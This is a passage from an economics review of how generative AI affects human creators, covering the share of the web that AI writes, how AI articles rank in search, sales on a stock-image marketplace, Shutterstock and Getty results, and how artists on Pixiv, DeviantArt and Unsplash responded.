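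Detection errors matter most when AI text is rare. He and Govindan give an example in which AI has written 5 per cent of sites and a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Even if the detector catches every AI-written site, about one in six of the sites it flags is human-written. Graphite tested its detectors on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT's release, and they wrongly flagged between 1.4 and 1.8 per cent. On 6,000 articles that Graphite generated with three recent models, each detector missed no more than 2 per cent on average. Errors of that size hardly affect an estimate that AI wrote 50 per cent of articles. However, Graphite did not test AI drafts that a person had edited, which are likely to be harder to detect.

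Cheaper detectors are missing text from newer AI tools. He and Govindan ran a free detector, Binoculars, on 15 pages per site. This method wrongly flagged only 0.12 per cent of human-written sites and missed about 2 per cent of AI-written ones from older models. In September 2026 they made 67 new sites with the latest AI tool from Wix, a website-building company, and the method caught none of them. Pangram's paid detector caught all 67, but checking 100,000 sites with it would have cost more than $100,000. Because the free method misses such sites, their 20.9 per cent estimate is a lower bound.

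Graphite's estimate of the AI share of new articles has stayed flat for over a year, while Visokay and colleagues estimate that the AI share of all pages has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before. Both can be true because new pages, about half of them AI-generated, are being added to an older stock written by people. Domains outside the 1 per cent best connected by links, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, account for 79 per cent of the increase since 2021. On the most heavily linked domains, such as Wikimedia, AI text appears on about 12 per cent of pages.

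### Places in search results

Most of the evidence on how AI articles perform in Google comes from companies that sell search or marketing services and whose commercial interests differ.

Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covers 31,493 search terms from June 2025. A detector classified 14 per cent of the articles on Google's first two pages of results as AI-generated, and 7 per cent of those in first place. The detector wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of human articles, so the real shares may be lower. If that error rate held for these search results, the shares would be about 10 and 3 per cent.

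Graphite contrasts this with AI's half share of new articles and concludes that AI content performs badly in search. The contrast overstates how badly, because articles of any age can rank and many of them predate ChatGPT. A fair test would compare AI and human articles of the same age on sites of similar standing. Graphite also paired AI and human pages that ranked for the same search term. The human pages ranked higher, but the difference could come from the writing or from the site's reputation.

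Loktionova (2026) analysed 42,000 blog pages in *Does AI content rank well in search?*, a study for Semrush, which sells an AI writing tool. About 80 per cent of the pages ranked first were human-written and 10 per cent were AI-generated. The gap was much narrower from fifth place down.

The newest data come from Ahrefs, which sells search-analysis software. *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content* (Law, 2026) found that pages with at least 80 per cent AI text made up 8.4 per cent of first places and 11.7 per cent of tenth places, a small difference. Google had indexed 49 per cent of pages with little AI text, and so could show them in results, against 40 per cent of pages with the most. The widest gap was in impressions, the number of times a page appears in search results. Pages with little or moderate AI text got two to three times as many as the rest. Law suspects that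 AI pages tend to be worse, but acknowledges that they may also be on newer, less trusted sites.

An earlier Ahrefs study of 600,000 pages found almost no link between AI text and search rank, according to Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Study Finds No Evidence Google Penalizes AI Content*. Over 86 per cent of high-ranking pages in the study contained some AI text. When nearly every page counts as partly AI-written, that category can't be used to tell good pages from bad ones, so findings depend heavily on whether researchers count pages with any AI text or only those with mostly AI text.

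University researchers He and Govindan found that sites dominated by AI text had hardly any disadvantage on Bing. They searched for 10,000 how-to questions in 2025. The AI-dominated sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for the others, and appeared in the results about as often. For 44 per cent of the questions, at least one of the first ten results came from an AI-dominated site. Google may be stricter than Bing, or how-to questions may suit AI. Google's written policy, which *SlopShape* (2026) quotes, targets pages mass-produced to manipulate rankings, whether or not people use software to make them.

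None of these studies counted visits, and Graphite only suspects that AI articles get less traffic. The best traffic figures are for competition from search engines' own answers rather than from new articles. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in German and French as Google introduced AI summaries above its results. The summaries reduced search traffic to the English articles by about 5 per cent. Wikipedia does not depend on advertising, but publishers that do would lose income from the same drop in visits.

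### Lost commissions and extra pages

Much of the AI text on the web probably did not take work from human writers. He and Govindan traced 18 sites to a single advertising account. Each site covers a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits every article to an invented author. Together they hold over 290,000 posts. Graphite puts the price of a human-written article in the hundreds of dollars. Even at $100 each, the posts would have cost $29 million, which nobody would have spent on such sites. The effect is less clear for the plumbers and clinics whose sites He and Govindan found full of AI text, because some might once have paid a copywriter, while others would have had a single page with a telephone number.

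Other sites did switch from human writing. In a study of 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, He and Govindan found that the later pages scored as clearly more machine-like on 14 per cent of sites. Randomly shuffling the dates produced the same pattern on only about 1 per cent. One site on employee benefits kept the same author name and topics, but its posts became shorter and more formulaic. The original writer may have lost the work, or may now be using a chatbot to do it.

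A rough calculation suggests how much of the output is extra. Among established sites that He and Govindan found in Bing's results, those dominated by AI text had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after ChatGPT as before, at the median, while the others had 0.7 times as many. At those rates, a site that used to publish 100 pages might have published 70 without AI but now publishes 230. At most 70 of those pages replace ones a person would have written, so at least 160 are extra. This assumes that the two groups would have changed at the same rate without AI, which is doubtful, since owners who turned to AI may already have been keener to expand.

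In advertising, too, AI may both add to human work and replace it. Taboola's advertisers ran AI pictures beside human-made ones in the same campaigns, so in those cases AI added versions without removing the originals. Small and inexperienced advertisers gained most from AI pictures, and they are presumably the least likely to have hired a designer. But larger advertisers still have a reason to stop commissioning human-made pictures, because AI pictures draw clicks equally well for far less money.

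In Semrush's survey of 224 search marketers, 64 per cent said people led their process with help from AI, and 23 per cent said they used no AI. These self-reported answers are hard to check, and a team can keep a person in charge while paying fewer writers. The lost work would show up in freelance commissions, which page counts and rankings do not measure.

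## A stock-image marketplace before and after it admitted AI images

Sales data can show whether AI-made work takes sales from people if AI work enters one part of a market but not another. That happened on the stock-image site Goldberg and Lam studied, so their work comes closer to measuring displacement than the advertising and web studies do.

### Ordinary subjects and brands

The site announced in December 2022 that sellers would have to label pictures made with AI. Because of copyright concerns, it refused AI pictures that show real brands or are intended for news. It began accepting other AI pictures in mid-2023. From then on, a photograph of a tennis ball competed with AI pictures on the site, but a photograph of a Starbucks café did not.

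Goldberg and Lam treated each search keyword as a small market. They started from a keyword such as "road rage" and followed the site's suggestions for related keywords until these repeated ones they already had. They kept only keywords with fewer than 10,000 pictures, so that a buyer could see the pictures under one keyword as real alternatives. Of the 1,841 markets, 395 centred on brands. The pictures came from 62,124 sellers, and only 8 per cent of the pictures appeared under more than one keyword.

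The site kept its uniform price after it admitted AI images, so price cuts cannot explain any change in sales. It suspends sellers who hide their use of AI and removes all their pictures, so its AI labels are probably more reliable than the detection software researchers use on text.

Before the change, an average brand keyword received 44 new pictures a month and an average ordinary keyword 37, both from about ten sellers. Demand differed far more, with about 82 per cent of new pictures selling under the brand keywords and 24 per cent under the ordinary ones. The two groups are still comparable because they mostly moved in parallel in the year before the announcement.

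The regression behind the main results has this form, where the count is the number of pictures, sellers or sales under one keyword in one month:

log(count + 1) = keyword effect + month effect + β₁ (ordinary keyword, months 1 to 6) + β₂ (ordinary keyword, month 7 onwards)

The keyword effect controls for each market's usual size, and the month effect controls for site-wide fluctuations. β₁ measures the change in ordinary markets between the announcement and the arrival of AI pictures, and β₂ measures the change afterwards. Because the regression uses logarithms, each β has to be converted into a percentage. For new pictures β₂ is 0.786, and e to the power 0.786 is 2.19, a rise of 119 per cent. The paper's introduction gives 78 per cent, which comes from reading 0.786 directly as a percentage, an approximation that works only for small coefficients.

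### More pictures, fewer human sales

Goldberg has since revised the estimates. The table compares the 2025 paper's headline figures, the percentages that follow from its main regression, and the figures in the abstract of his May 2026 talk (Ryan Institute, *AI & Innovation Speaker Series*, 2026).

| Monthly change in markets open to AI | 2025 headline | 2025 regression | 2026 abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
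| All new pictures | +78% | +119% | +136% |
| New pictures made without AI | about 800 fewer | −20% | −15% |
| All active sellers | +88% | +89% | +47% |
| Sellers uploading pictures made without AI | −23% | −22% | −29% |
| All sales | +39% | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of pictures made without AI | down, no figure | −32% | −28% |
| Predicted quality of new pictures | +2% | +0.9% | +10% |

Sales of human-made pictures fell more than their supply. In the 2025 regression there were 20 per cent fewer new human-made pictures and 32 per cent fewer sales, so sales per picture fell by about 15 per cent (0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85). The 2026 figures also give 15 per cent. The fall in sales per picture looks like substitution, because the pictures were on offer and buyers chose others. The rest of the lost sales reflects crowding out, since people uploaded less.

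Some of the decline came in the six months between the announcement and the first AI pictures, when new human pictures fell by about 14 per cent and their sales by 13 per cent. One seller on a forum asked how anyone could compete with people who easily generate a hundred images. Goldberg and Lam suggest that customers also came less often once there were fewer new pictures.

It is harder to tell how many people left. A photographer who switched entirely to AI disappears from the count of sellers uploading human-made pictures, just as one who gave up does. Notebookcheck's *AI-generated images found to make more money on Adobe Stock* describes data on one group of Adobe Stock sellers, of whom 13 per cent used AI. Most of those AI users either still made about 90 per cent of their uploads without it or had switched to it almost completely. In the 2026 figures, sales of human-made pictures and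 the number of people uploading them fell by almost the same proportion, so average sales per remaining human seller hardly changed. The people who stopped uploading human-made work therefore account for most of the loss, though the remaining sellers may have sold more to begin with.

AI pictures added sales as well as replacing sales of human-made ones. When Goldberg and Lam repeated the analysis using sales counts instead of their logarithms, total monthly sales per keyword rose by 3.4 while human sales fell by 3.5. That implies AI pictures sold about 6.9, roughly half of which replaced a human sale. The estimates for total and human sales each have a margin of error of about 3.3, so the true proportion could be very different. Extra sales also may not mean extra spending, because subscribers pay nothing more for downloads within their existing allowance.

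### Variety

To measure variety, Goldberg and Lam used a Google model that turns each picture into about a thousand numbers, so that pictures with similar content get similar numbers. They then calculated how far each month's new pictures lay from the average picture in the same market before AI. Their main result is a rise in variety of 28 to 35 per cent, depending on how they measured distance.

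Their regression results do not support a rise of that size. The estimated changes are 2.8 per cent of the average value for one distance measure and 3.5 per cent for the two others, so the headline figure probably has a misplaced decimal point. A separate measure, the spread of pictures within a month, rose by about 6 per cent overall but fell by about 4 per cent among human-made pictures.

Goldberg's view of the AI pictures' variety has also become less favourable. In 2025 he told Stanford's business school that they were not just copies of one another or of existing pictures (Waikar, 2025, *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*). The 2026 abstract from the Ryan Institute instead describes them as heavily concentrated in a few kinds of image, which may limit their value, and finds that human sellers responded by moving into niches. This is closer to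 the findings on short stories, where AI increases the number of stories but many of them are alike.

### Why the remaining human pictures scored higher

The quality score comes from a model that predicts whether a picture will sell. The model is a random forest, a program that combines the answers of many small decision trees. Goldberg and Lam trained it on three quarters of the pictures from before the change and tested its predictions on the rest. New pictures scored 49.4 out of 100 on average. After the marketplace admitted AI images, the average rose by 0.45 points overall and by 0.12 points among human-made pictures.

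An average score can rise because weaker sellers leave, even if nobody improves. If three sellers' pictures score 40, 50 and 60 and the first seller leaves, the average goes from 50 to 55. Goldberg believes this happened, and the timing supports him, because the average for human-made pictures had already risen by 0.14 points in the six months before the site admitted AI pictures.

Goldberg and Lam conclude that some sellers with a substantial share of sales also left. They base this on an index of how concentrated sales were, which adds up the squares of sellers' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 when one seller has everything. Among human-made pictures, the index rose by 539 from an average of 1,400. Buyers did not clearly end up with better human-made pictures either. The average score of those that sold did not change by a detectable amount, perhaps because good ones had become harder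 to find among the new arrivals.

The program that calculates the score was not trained on any AI pictures, so it rates them by how closely they resemble photographs and drawings that used to sell. It cannot account for buyers' dislike of an artificial look, which the research on advertisements suggests can matter a great deal. New pictures also improved on the site's own quality ranking, but the site does not disclose how that ranking works.

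### Pictures of people and niche subjects

A seller who uploads a picture of a recognisable person must also supply that person's signed consent, called a model release. This rule makes AI pictures of people awkward to sell, since an invented face may resemble someone real. But AI also saves more money on these pictures, because nobody has to hire a model. Goldberg and Lam compared markets made up mostly of pictures of people with other markets, and separately compared small markets with large ones, using 374 pictures as the dividing line. Their estimates, converted into percentages, are as follows.

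| Change after AI arrived | People | Other subjects | Small markets | Large markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new pictures | +145% | +87% | +163% | +85% |
| New human-made pictures | −17% | −23% | −13% | −25% |
| All sales | +59% | +33% | +63% | +35% |
| Sales of human-made pictures | −32% | −31% | −23% | −38% |
| Share of new human-made pictures that sell (points) | −6.8 | −4.0 | −7.2 | −4.2 |

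Human sellers withdrew less from pictures of people than from other pictures, which Goldberg and Lam take as a sign that consent rules and clear labels help human and AI work coexist. But sales of human-made pictures fell by about the same amount whether or not they showed people, and the chance that a new human-made picture would sell fell more if it showed a person. The rules may have encouraged photographers to keep uploading without bringing them more buyers.

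Human sellers lost a smaller share of their output and sales in niche markets than in large ones, although the paper also warns that niche markets are particularly at risk because AI pictures became a larger part of what they offer. The losses were probably smaller because niche markets had been short of pictures. If a keyword returns only a few dozen results, an AI picture may serve a customer who would have left with nothing, whereas in a large market it competes with hundreds of adequate photographs. One row of the table does fit the warning, since a new human-made picture's chance of selling fell more in niche markets.

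### Weak points of the comparison

The estimated losses are too big if sellers moved from ordinary subjects into brand pictures to get away from AI. Goldberg and Lam tested for this by giving more weight to the brand markets whose pictures least resembled those in each ordinary market, because they expected few people to move between such different subjects. The estimated fall in new human-made pictures shrank from 20 to 13 per cent, and the fall in sellers from 22 to 17 per cent. The sales table for this test has muddled headings, but if its columns follow the usual order, human sales fell by about 15 per cent instead of 32, and the chance that a new human-made picture would sell fell by only about one percentage point.

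This affects the explanation for the loss as well as its size. If human output fell by 13 per cent and human sales by 15, almost all of the loss came from people uploading less, and very little from buyers switching to AI pictures. The evidence that AI images crowded out human uploads holds up better under the test than the evidence that buyers substituted AI images for human ones.

The sales measure is crude because it shows whether a picture had ever sold, but not when or how often. Goldberg and Lam assumed that any sale took place in the month of upload. They collected part of the data again two weeks later to estimate how long pictures take to sell. When they used that estimate to spread sales over time, the estimated growth in total sales dropped from 48 per cent to 13 per cent, while the fall in sales of human-made pictures stayed close to a third.

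The study's largest gap is that its data leave out repeat sales and old pictures. If a magazine that used to license the same 2019 photograph every spring takes an AI picture instead, the photographer loses income, but the loss doesn't appear in the data. Photographers who depend on income from older work might therefore have lost more than the study shows, or less if buyers kept returning to work they already knew.

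Two other checks put the fall in human sales at 38 and 41 per cent. One matched ordinary markets with brand markets of similar size, and the other used a method suited to raw counts. Across all the estimates, human sales fell by about 15 to 41 per cent, while total sales rose by 13 to 82 per cent. The loss to human sellers is therefore much better established than the size of the market's growth.

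The data end in early 2024, less than a year after the first AI pictures went on sale, and image generators have improved a great deal since then.

### AI's share of stock libraries since then

In Goldberg and Lam's data, AI accounted for 36 per cent of new pictures in the markets that allowed AI images. They quote an anonymous seller's unchecked claim, from a forum, that AI made up 85 to 90 per cent of the million files the site was adding each week. Adobe Stock, where AI images were almost half of the total by May 2025, has limited how much sellers may upload because of the volume, according to PetaPixel.

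AI images make up a large share of the library, but in the sample that Notebookcheck describes, 9 per cent of them had sold at least once, compared with 13 per cent of all images. The sample covers only sellers who subscribe to a sales-tracking service. The AI images had also been on the site for less time, so the gap may have closed since.

### Buyers who make their own pictures

A customer who starts generating pictures instead of buying them appears in a marketplace's data only as a missing sale, and the comparison with brand markets can hide even that. If a tenth of the site's customers left to make their own pictures, and sales fell by a tenth under both ordinary and brand keywords, subtracting one fall from the other would show no effect, although every seller on the site had lost income.

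If outside AI tools replace pictures of tennis balls more easily than pictures of Starbucks cafés, the method counts the resulting difference in sales as an effect of the AI pictures on the site. Some of the measured fall in human sales may therefore have come from customers making their own pictures with Midjourney. AI would still have displaced human work in that case, but banning AI pictures from the site would not have prevented it.

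Goldberg and Lam doubted that many of the site's customers would leave, and pointed out that its total sales had grown. Agency accounts from the same period gave their view some support. CEPIC's *The Silent Collapse* (2025), an article on the website of a trade body for picture agencies, notes that Shutterstock saw no "material displacement" of its licensing by AI in late 2024. The article also estimates that the industry might lose 232 to 698 million dollars a year, but that range is based only on an assumption that AI takes 5 to 15 per cent of demand.

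Shutterstock's figures have since become much worse. Shutterstock (2025) reported that paid downloads were almost flat in the third quarter of 2025, at 111.7 million against 112.3 million a year earlier. The table shows what followed. The table's first-quarter figures are the half-year totals in Shutterstock (2026) minus the second quarter. Its third-quarter figures come from secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing.

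| Change from a year earlier | Content revenue | Paid downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2025 | −11% | −14% |
| First quarter 2026 | −12% | −14% |
| Second quarter 2026 | −17% | −12% |
| Third quarter 2026 | −19% | −19% |

Content revenue is what customers pay to license pictures, video, music and 3D models. It also includes what they pay for images they generate with Shutterstock's own AI tool, so income from contributors' work may have fallen faster than the table shows. The number of subscribers fell by 16 per cent in the year to September 2026, from 1,060,000 to 890,000.

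The timing fits the idea that customers are now making their own pictures, but Shutterstock had other problems. It spent 16 per cent less on sales and marketing in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before. In May 2026 it paid 35 million dollars to settle a complaint from the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, over how customers join and cancel subscriptions. It also agreed to change both processes, and those changes alone could lower the number of subscribers. A planned merger with its rival Getty Images collapsed in June. None of this explains why downloads were already down 14 per cent at the end of 2025, before the cuts and the settlement. There is no comparison group to separate the causes.

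Getty's managers have been more willing to blame AI. According to CFi.CN's *GETY二季度业绩大失预期 AI搜索颠覆与并购成本双重打击* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's second quarter, they said that generative AI had sharply reduced the number of people arriving from search engines, which hurt recruitment at iStock, Getty's cheaper site. They also said that clients were making more content in-house and that AI was speeding this up. The first complaint is about AI answers in search results and the second is about AI pictures, but an illustrator's royalty statement would not show which had led to a lost sale.

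Getty's total revenue fell by only 2.5 per cent in that quarter, to 229.1 million dollars. StockStory's *Getty Images (NYSE:GETY) Misses Q2 CY2026 Revenue Estimates, Stock Drops 15.2%* (2026) quotes Getty's chief executive as saying that the parts of the business serving large companies were still growing. Large companies have more to lose from a copyright dispute, which fits Goldberg and Lam's argument that trustworthy sourcing keeps customers. It also suggests that the argument holds less well for the small businesses and bloggers who buy from cheap sites. Getty's filing for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 is poor evidence of lost demand. Rijo's *Getty Images files Chapter 11 to cut more than $500m of debt* (2026) explains that the plan is mainly about reducing debt, and the failed merger had cost Getty over 100 million dollars.

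### What contributors earn

Shutterstock does not report contributors' earnings separately in its accounts, but fewer paid downloads mean lower royalties. Content revenue per paid download fell from about $1.77 in the second quarter of 2025 to $1.68 a year later, so higher prices did not make up for the lost volume. If contributors received the same share of content revenue in both years, their combined royalties fell by 17 per cent. If the number of contributors grew, the fall per person was larger.

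Shutterstock owed contributors $98.3 million in June 2026, up from $94.2 million in December. The increase does not necessarily mean that contributors earned more, because the unpaid balance can grow even while earnings shrink.

Shutterstock now sells AI editing of human-made pictures as an alternative to generating new ones. Contributors still earn a royalty when a customer alters their picture with the company's AI tools and then licenses the result, but they earn nothing when a customer generates the whole picture in another company's software.

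## Illustrators on Pixiv, DeviantArt and Unsplash

Unlike stock-image sellers, who earn royalties, illustrators and photographers on art-sharing sites mostly earn nothing from an upload, because anyone can look at it for free. They post to find an audience, and some later sell that audience subscriptions, commissions or books. AI gives them two reasons to post less, since AI pictures may draw viewers away and companies may train AI models on the artists' own pictures.

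### Pixiv after the anime generator

Pixiv is the world's largest site for art in the style of Japanese animation and comics, with more than 100 million registered users. On 3 October 2022 the American company Anlatan added an image generator to NovelAI, its subscription writing service. The generator drew anime characters much better than earlier tools and cost as little as 10 dollars a month. In November 2022 about 22 per cent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-made, compared with 4 per cent of new comics.

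Comics were harder to generate than single illustrations because a character has to look the same in every panel. When Kim and colleagues gave the generator the same request twice, for a character playing a guitar in a business suit, the guitar straps and shirt buttons came out different. Such differences don't matter in a single picture but would be a problem in a comic, so the study uses comic artists as the comparison group for illustrators.

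The data cover about 10.5 million posts from April 2021 to March 2023, by 674,668 illustrators and 59,887 comic artists who were active before the launch. Artists must declare AI-made posts, Pixiv runs its own detection software, and users report suspicious pictures, such as those showing characters with six fingers. When Kim and colleagues collected the AI labels again in May 2024, hardly any had changed.

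Only 0.49 per cent of incumbent illustrators and 0.27 per cent of incumbent comic artists made more than half of their later posts with AI, though this count misses anyone who used AI for a first sketch and drew the rest by hand. Illustrators who joined after the launch made almost 90 per cent of the AI posts. About 23,000 of these newcomers relied mainly on AI, and they averaged 15 posts a month, compared with 1.6 for incumbent illustrators.

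After the launch, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 per cent relative to comic artists'. Uploads by the two groups had followed parallel trends before then. In individual months, the fall ranged from 5 to 18 per cent. The regression controls for each artist's usual output and each franchise's monthly popularity, since a new Naruto series would prompt more Naruto drawings.

The 10.1 per cent figure probably understates the loss, because the data leave out most of the effect of artists quitting. Kim and colleagues count each artist only from the first month with a post to the last. An illustrator who posted three pictures a month and quit for good in November drops out of the average from then on, instead of being counted as posting zero. If more illustrators than comic artists quit, the true fall was larger.

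### Sellers, hobbyists and the busiest artists

Kim and colleagues call artists commercial if more than half of their earlier posts linked to somewhere that sells their work, such as the subscription site Patreon. Uploads fell by 14.3 per cent among commercial illustrators and 9.4 per cent among the rest, but the regression does not quite support the conclusion that people who depend on the income cut back most.

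Each figure compares illustrators with comic artists of the same kind. After the launch, commercial comic artists uploaded about 12 per cent more relative to other comic artists. The coefficients add up to a rise of about 6 per cent in commercial illustrators' uploads relative to those of non-commercial illustrators. Commercial illustrators fell further behind their comparison group because that group was growing. The 14.3 per cent is right if commercial illustrators would have grown in the same way without AI, but too high if comic artists who sell books were growing for reasons that didn't apply to illustrators, such as the return of big comics fairs after the pandemic.

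The effect also depended on how much people posted before the launch. The busiest 1 per cent of illustrators, who had posted more than 12 pictures a month, cut their uploads by about 15 per cent. Most of the others in the top half cut theirs by 7 to 10 per cent, while the bottom half, who had posted about once a month or less, posted 7 per cent more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helped less experienced artists with sketches and details, but they can't tell from their data whether it did. Studies of popular or professional artists report falls of 21 to 38 per cent, but the Pixiv results suggest that artists in general responded less strongly.

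### Lost bookmarks and crowded franchises

Kim and colleagues tested two explanations for the fall in uploads. One was that each picture got less attention after the launch, which they measured by bookmarks. Pixiv users bookmark pictures to save them in a personal collection, and the site records when they do so. After the launch, human-made illustrations gained 28 to 32 per cent fewer bookmarks a month than they would have if they had kept pace with comics. This drop was much larger than the one in uploads.

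Although Pixiv labelled AI illustrations, they got about 63 bookmarks a month in their first three months online, compared with 75 for other illustrations. These AI illustrations came from the few established illustrators who had switched to AI and already had followers, so newcomers' AI illustrations may have done worse.

The other explanation is direct competition from AI pictures on the same subject. Most posts on Pixiv are fan art about a franchise, such as Pokémon or the video game Genshin Impact. For each franchise, Kim and colleagues took the number of AI illustrations that newcomers posted per month after the launch and divided it by the number of all illustrations posted per month before it. If a franchise used to get 100 illustrations a month and newcomers then added 50 AI ones, its index is 0.5. Genshin Impact had the highest index. Artists' original characters, counted as one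 category, came second, so artists who drew their own characters also faced this competition. Pokémon had comparatively few AI pictures.

Illustrators in more crowded franchises lost far more attention. According to the fitted line, a franchise with an index 0.5 higher lost about 45 per cent more of its bookmarks per picture, but only about 7 per cent more of its uploads. The link with bookmarks is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the weaker link with uploads could be (p = 0.075). Many illustrators evidently kept drawing as their audience shrank, at least during the six months the data cover. People who draw for pleasure or because they love a particular game have reasons to continue that stock photographers lack.

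### New tags and more franchises

Artists label their posts with tags such as "black hair" or "school uniform", which viewers use to search. Kim and colleagues identified the 10 per cent of tags that AI posts had crowded most, and the 15 per cent of illustrators whose usual tags were most affected. Before the launch, about a fifth of these illustrators' tags came from the crowded group. Afterwards that share fell by about two percentage points, while other illustrators used slightly more of the crowded tags.

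Illustrators in the most crowded franchises also spread their work more widely. The number of franchises they drew in a month rose by 0.06 on average relative to other illustrators, equivalent to about one in 17 of them adding one franchise. Kim and colleagues interpret this as hedging, because AI pictures are less likely to flood all of an artist's subjects at once.

Both changes are small, and the first might have happened without AI. The researchers identified the most affected illustrators by their heavy past use of certain tags. Because artists' interests change, that group will tend to use those tags less later, while other illustrators will tend to use them more. Kim and colleagues did not use comic artists to check for this, since comics carry different tags.

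### Withdrawal over training data

Artists on DeviantArt, one of the earliest online art sites, were angry mainly about the use of their art to train AI. On 11 November 2022 the site launched its own image generator, DreamUp, and by default made all members' art available for AI training. It reversed the default two days later, but by then some artists had closed their accounts or stopped posting.

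In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2024) compared 4,388 digital artists, who work in programs such as Photoshop, with 559 makers of jewellery, dolls and woodwork, whom image generators threaten less. No one in either group posted AI work, and all had been featured on the site's daily selection before 2021. After the launch, the digital artists published 21 per cent fewer works than the comparison group would suggest. A few very prolific artists affect this estimate, which falls to 14 per cent when Lin caps the highest monthly counts.

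The most informative test used 1,467 of the artists who also had professional or business accounts on Instagram. They posted 24 per cent less on DeviantArt, but the number of their Instagram posts did not change detectably. The margin of error runs from 18 per cent fewer Instagram posts to 8 per cent more, so some decline is possible. Still, the artists seem to have kept making pictures and withheld some of them from DeviantArt. Judging by likes on Instagram, they did not withhold their best work.

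Lin also found no clear loss of attention. Favourites per work, DeviantArt's nearest equivalent to bookmarks, fell by about 6 per cent, with a margin of error from a 21 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. That range excludes a loss as large as Pixiv's. Lin's artists were established, so their followers may have gone straight to their pages. Pixiv's data include hundreds of thousands of people whom viewers find by searching. Prices did not change detectably among the 252 artists who sold high-resolution downloads.

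An earlier case on Unsplash separates the effect of AI training from that of AI competition more clearly. Unsplash is a stock-photo site where photographers give their pictures away. In August 2020 it released data on 25,000 nature photos for uses that included training commercial AI, without asking or paying the photographers. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compares the 8,298 contributors whose photos were included with 3,754 whose photos met the same criteria but fell outside the 25,000 limit. Contributors in the first group cut their uploads by an average of 1.1 pictures a month, or 38 per cent. The pictures were free and popular image generators did not appear until two years later, so lost sales to AI can't explain why the photographers uploaded less.

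| Site | What happened | Who reacted | Comparison group | Fall in uploads | Instagram posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixiv | An outside company launched an anime generator, October 2022 | Illustrators | Comic artists | 10% | Not studied |
| DeviantArt | The site launched a generator and opened members' art to training, November 2022 | Digital artists | Craft makers | 21% | No clear change |
| Unsplash | The site released photos for AI training, August 2020 | Photographers in the release | Photographers who narrowly missed it | 38% | No clear change |

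The Unsplash figure may be too high. Photographers with many pictures were more likely to have one in the release, so the affected group had been uploading about three pictures a month and the comparison group about one. If everyone had lost interest and posted 30 per cent less, the affected group would have dropped by about 0.9 pictures a month and the comparison group by 0.3, and the difference of 0.6 would have appeared as an effect of the release. Peukert and colleagues report that a model based on proportions gives broadly similar results, although the heaviest uploaders strongly influence its results. The break in the data also came immediately after the release, following 18 months with little change, which a gradual loss of interest would not produce.

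Photographers seem to have known and cared about the release. Those with one photo in it cut their uploads by 22 per cent and those with several by 45 per cent. Photographers who advertised themselves as available for hire cut theirs by 1.6 pictures a month, against 0.7 for the rest. The overall effect grew from 34 to 49 per cent after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion came out. Affected photographers were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, the site's paid service, which bars AI training. According to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, nobody asked the photographers why they posted less. They may have been protesting, or protecting themselves because they expected to compete with machines trained on their own work.

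Compass Lexecon's *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (2026) summarises a study of two Chinese sites by Hongxian Huang, Runshan Fu and Anindya Ghose. Artists became less active on Lofter after it launched an AI image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI art. In their posts they objected that AI produced poor work, infringed copyright and might replace them. According to Lin, an earlier version of the study found that artists on Lofter published 40 to 50 per cent fewer works, and that the fall persisted after the site removed the generator. Lost trust in the site is therefore a likelier cause of the lasting fall than competition from the generator.

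This withdrawal is not displacement in the strict sense, because AI-made work did not cause it. It can still harm artists who give up a site that brought them customers, and it leaves viewers with fewer human-made pictures to choose from.

### Artists who use AI

About 11 per cent of the artists in Lin's full sample had posted at least one work labelled as AI, a much looser test of AI use than the one for Pixiv. Those among them who had joined before 2021 published 55 to 60 per cent more after DreamUp arrived. Newcomers using AI published far more than that. The digital artists who joined in August 2023 averaged about 1,500 works a month in their first three months, and works by such prolific newcomers got fewer downloads than earlier members' work.

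Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, followed more than 53,000 artists on a large art-sharing site, 5,800 of whom adopted AI. Adopters posted about 7 extra works in the month they took up AI and 15 in the month after, before settling at roughly 25 per cent above their earlier output. Their work also went from earning about 2 favourites per 100 views before adoption to about 3 six months later. Favourites were spread more evenly among adopters than among other artists.

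People choose when to start using AI, and may do so when their enthusiasm for making pictures returns. Zhou and Lee ran several checks for this and got similar results. Favourites per view also don't measure how many people looked, so an artist could get a higher rate while reaching fewer viewers.

The adopters' subjects became less novel on average, although their most unusual pictures became more so. Their visual style became less novel both on average and in their most unusual pictures. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, studied 31,076 artists up to the end of 2023 and found that AI users produced more highly original works in total because they made more pictures, even though each picture was less likely to be original. At first a few very productive people made most of the original works, but after Stable Diffusion's release they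 came from a wider group.

Professionals may also use AI to save time rather than improve their work. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with professional illustrators in which AI sped up the early stages but made further effort less worthwhile. A significant number stopped early and accepted a worse final picture. This makes sense for someone paid by the piece, but it would tend to offset the higher ratings that Zhou and Lee found.

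### What free uploads show about income

A fall in uploads can mean different things for an artist's income. On the stock-image site, fewer new pictures meant fewer things to sell. On Pixiv, a free post works more like an advertisement, so an illustrator who posts less may be short of customers, too busy with paid commissions, or showing new work only to subscribers. The artists in Lin's study posted less on one site while apparently earning as much as before.

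Bookmarks are a better guide to income, because artists find subscribers and book buyers among the people who save their pictures. If each post gains about 29 per cent fewer bookmarks and artists upload 10 per cent fewer posts, total bookmarks fall by roughly 36 per cent (0.71 × 0.90 = 0.64). Income would probably fall by less at first, because existing subscribers go on paying and the viewers who left for AI pictures may have been unlikely to buy anything anyway.

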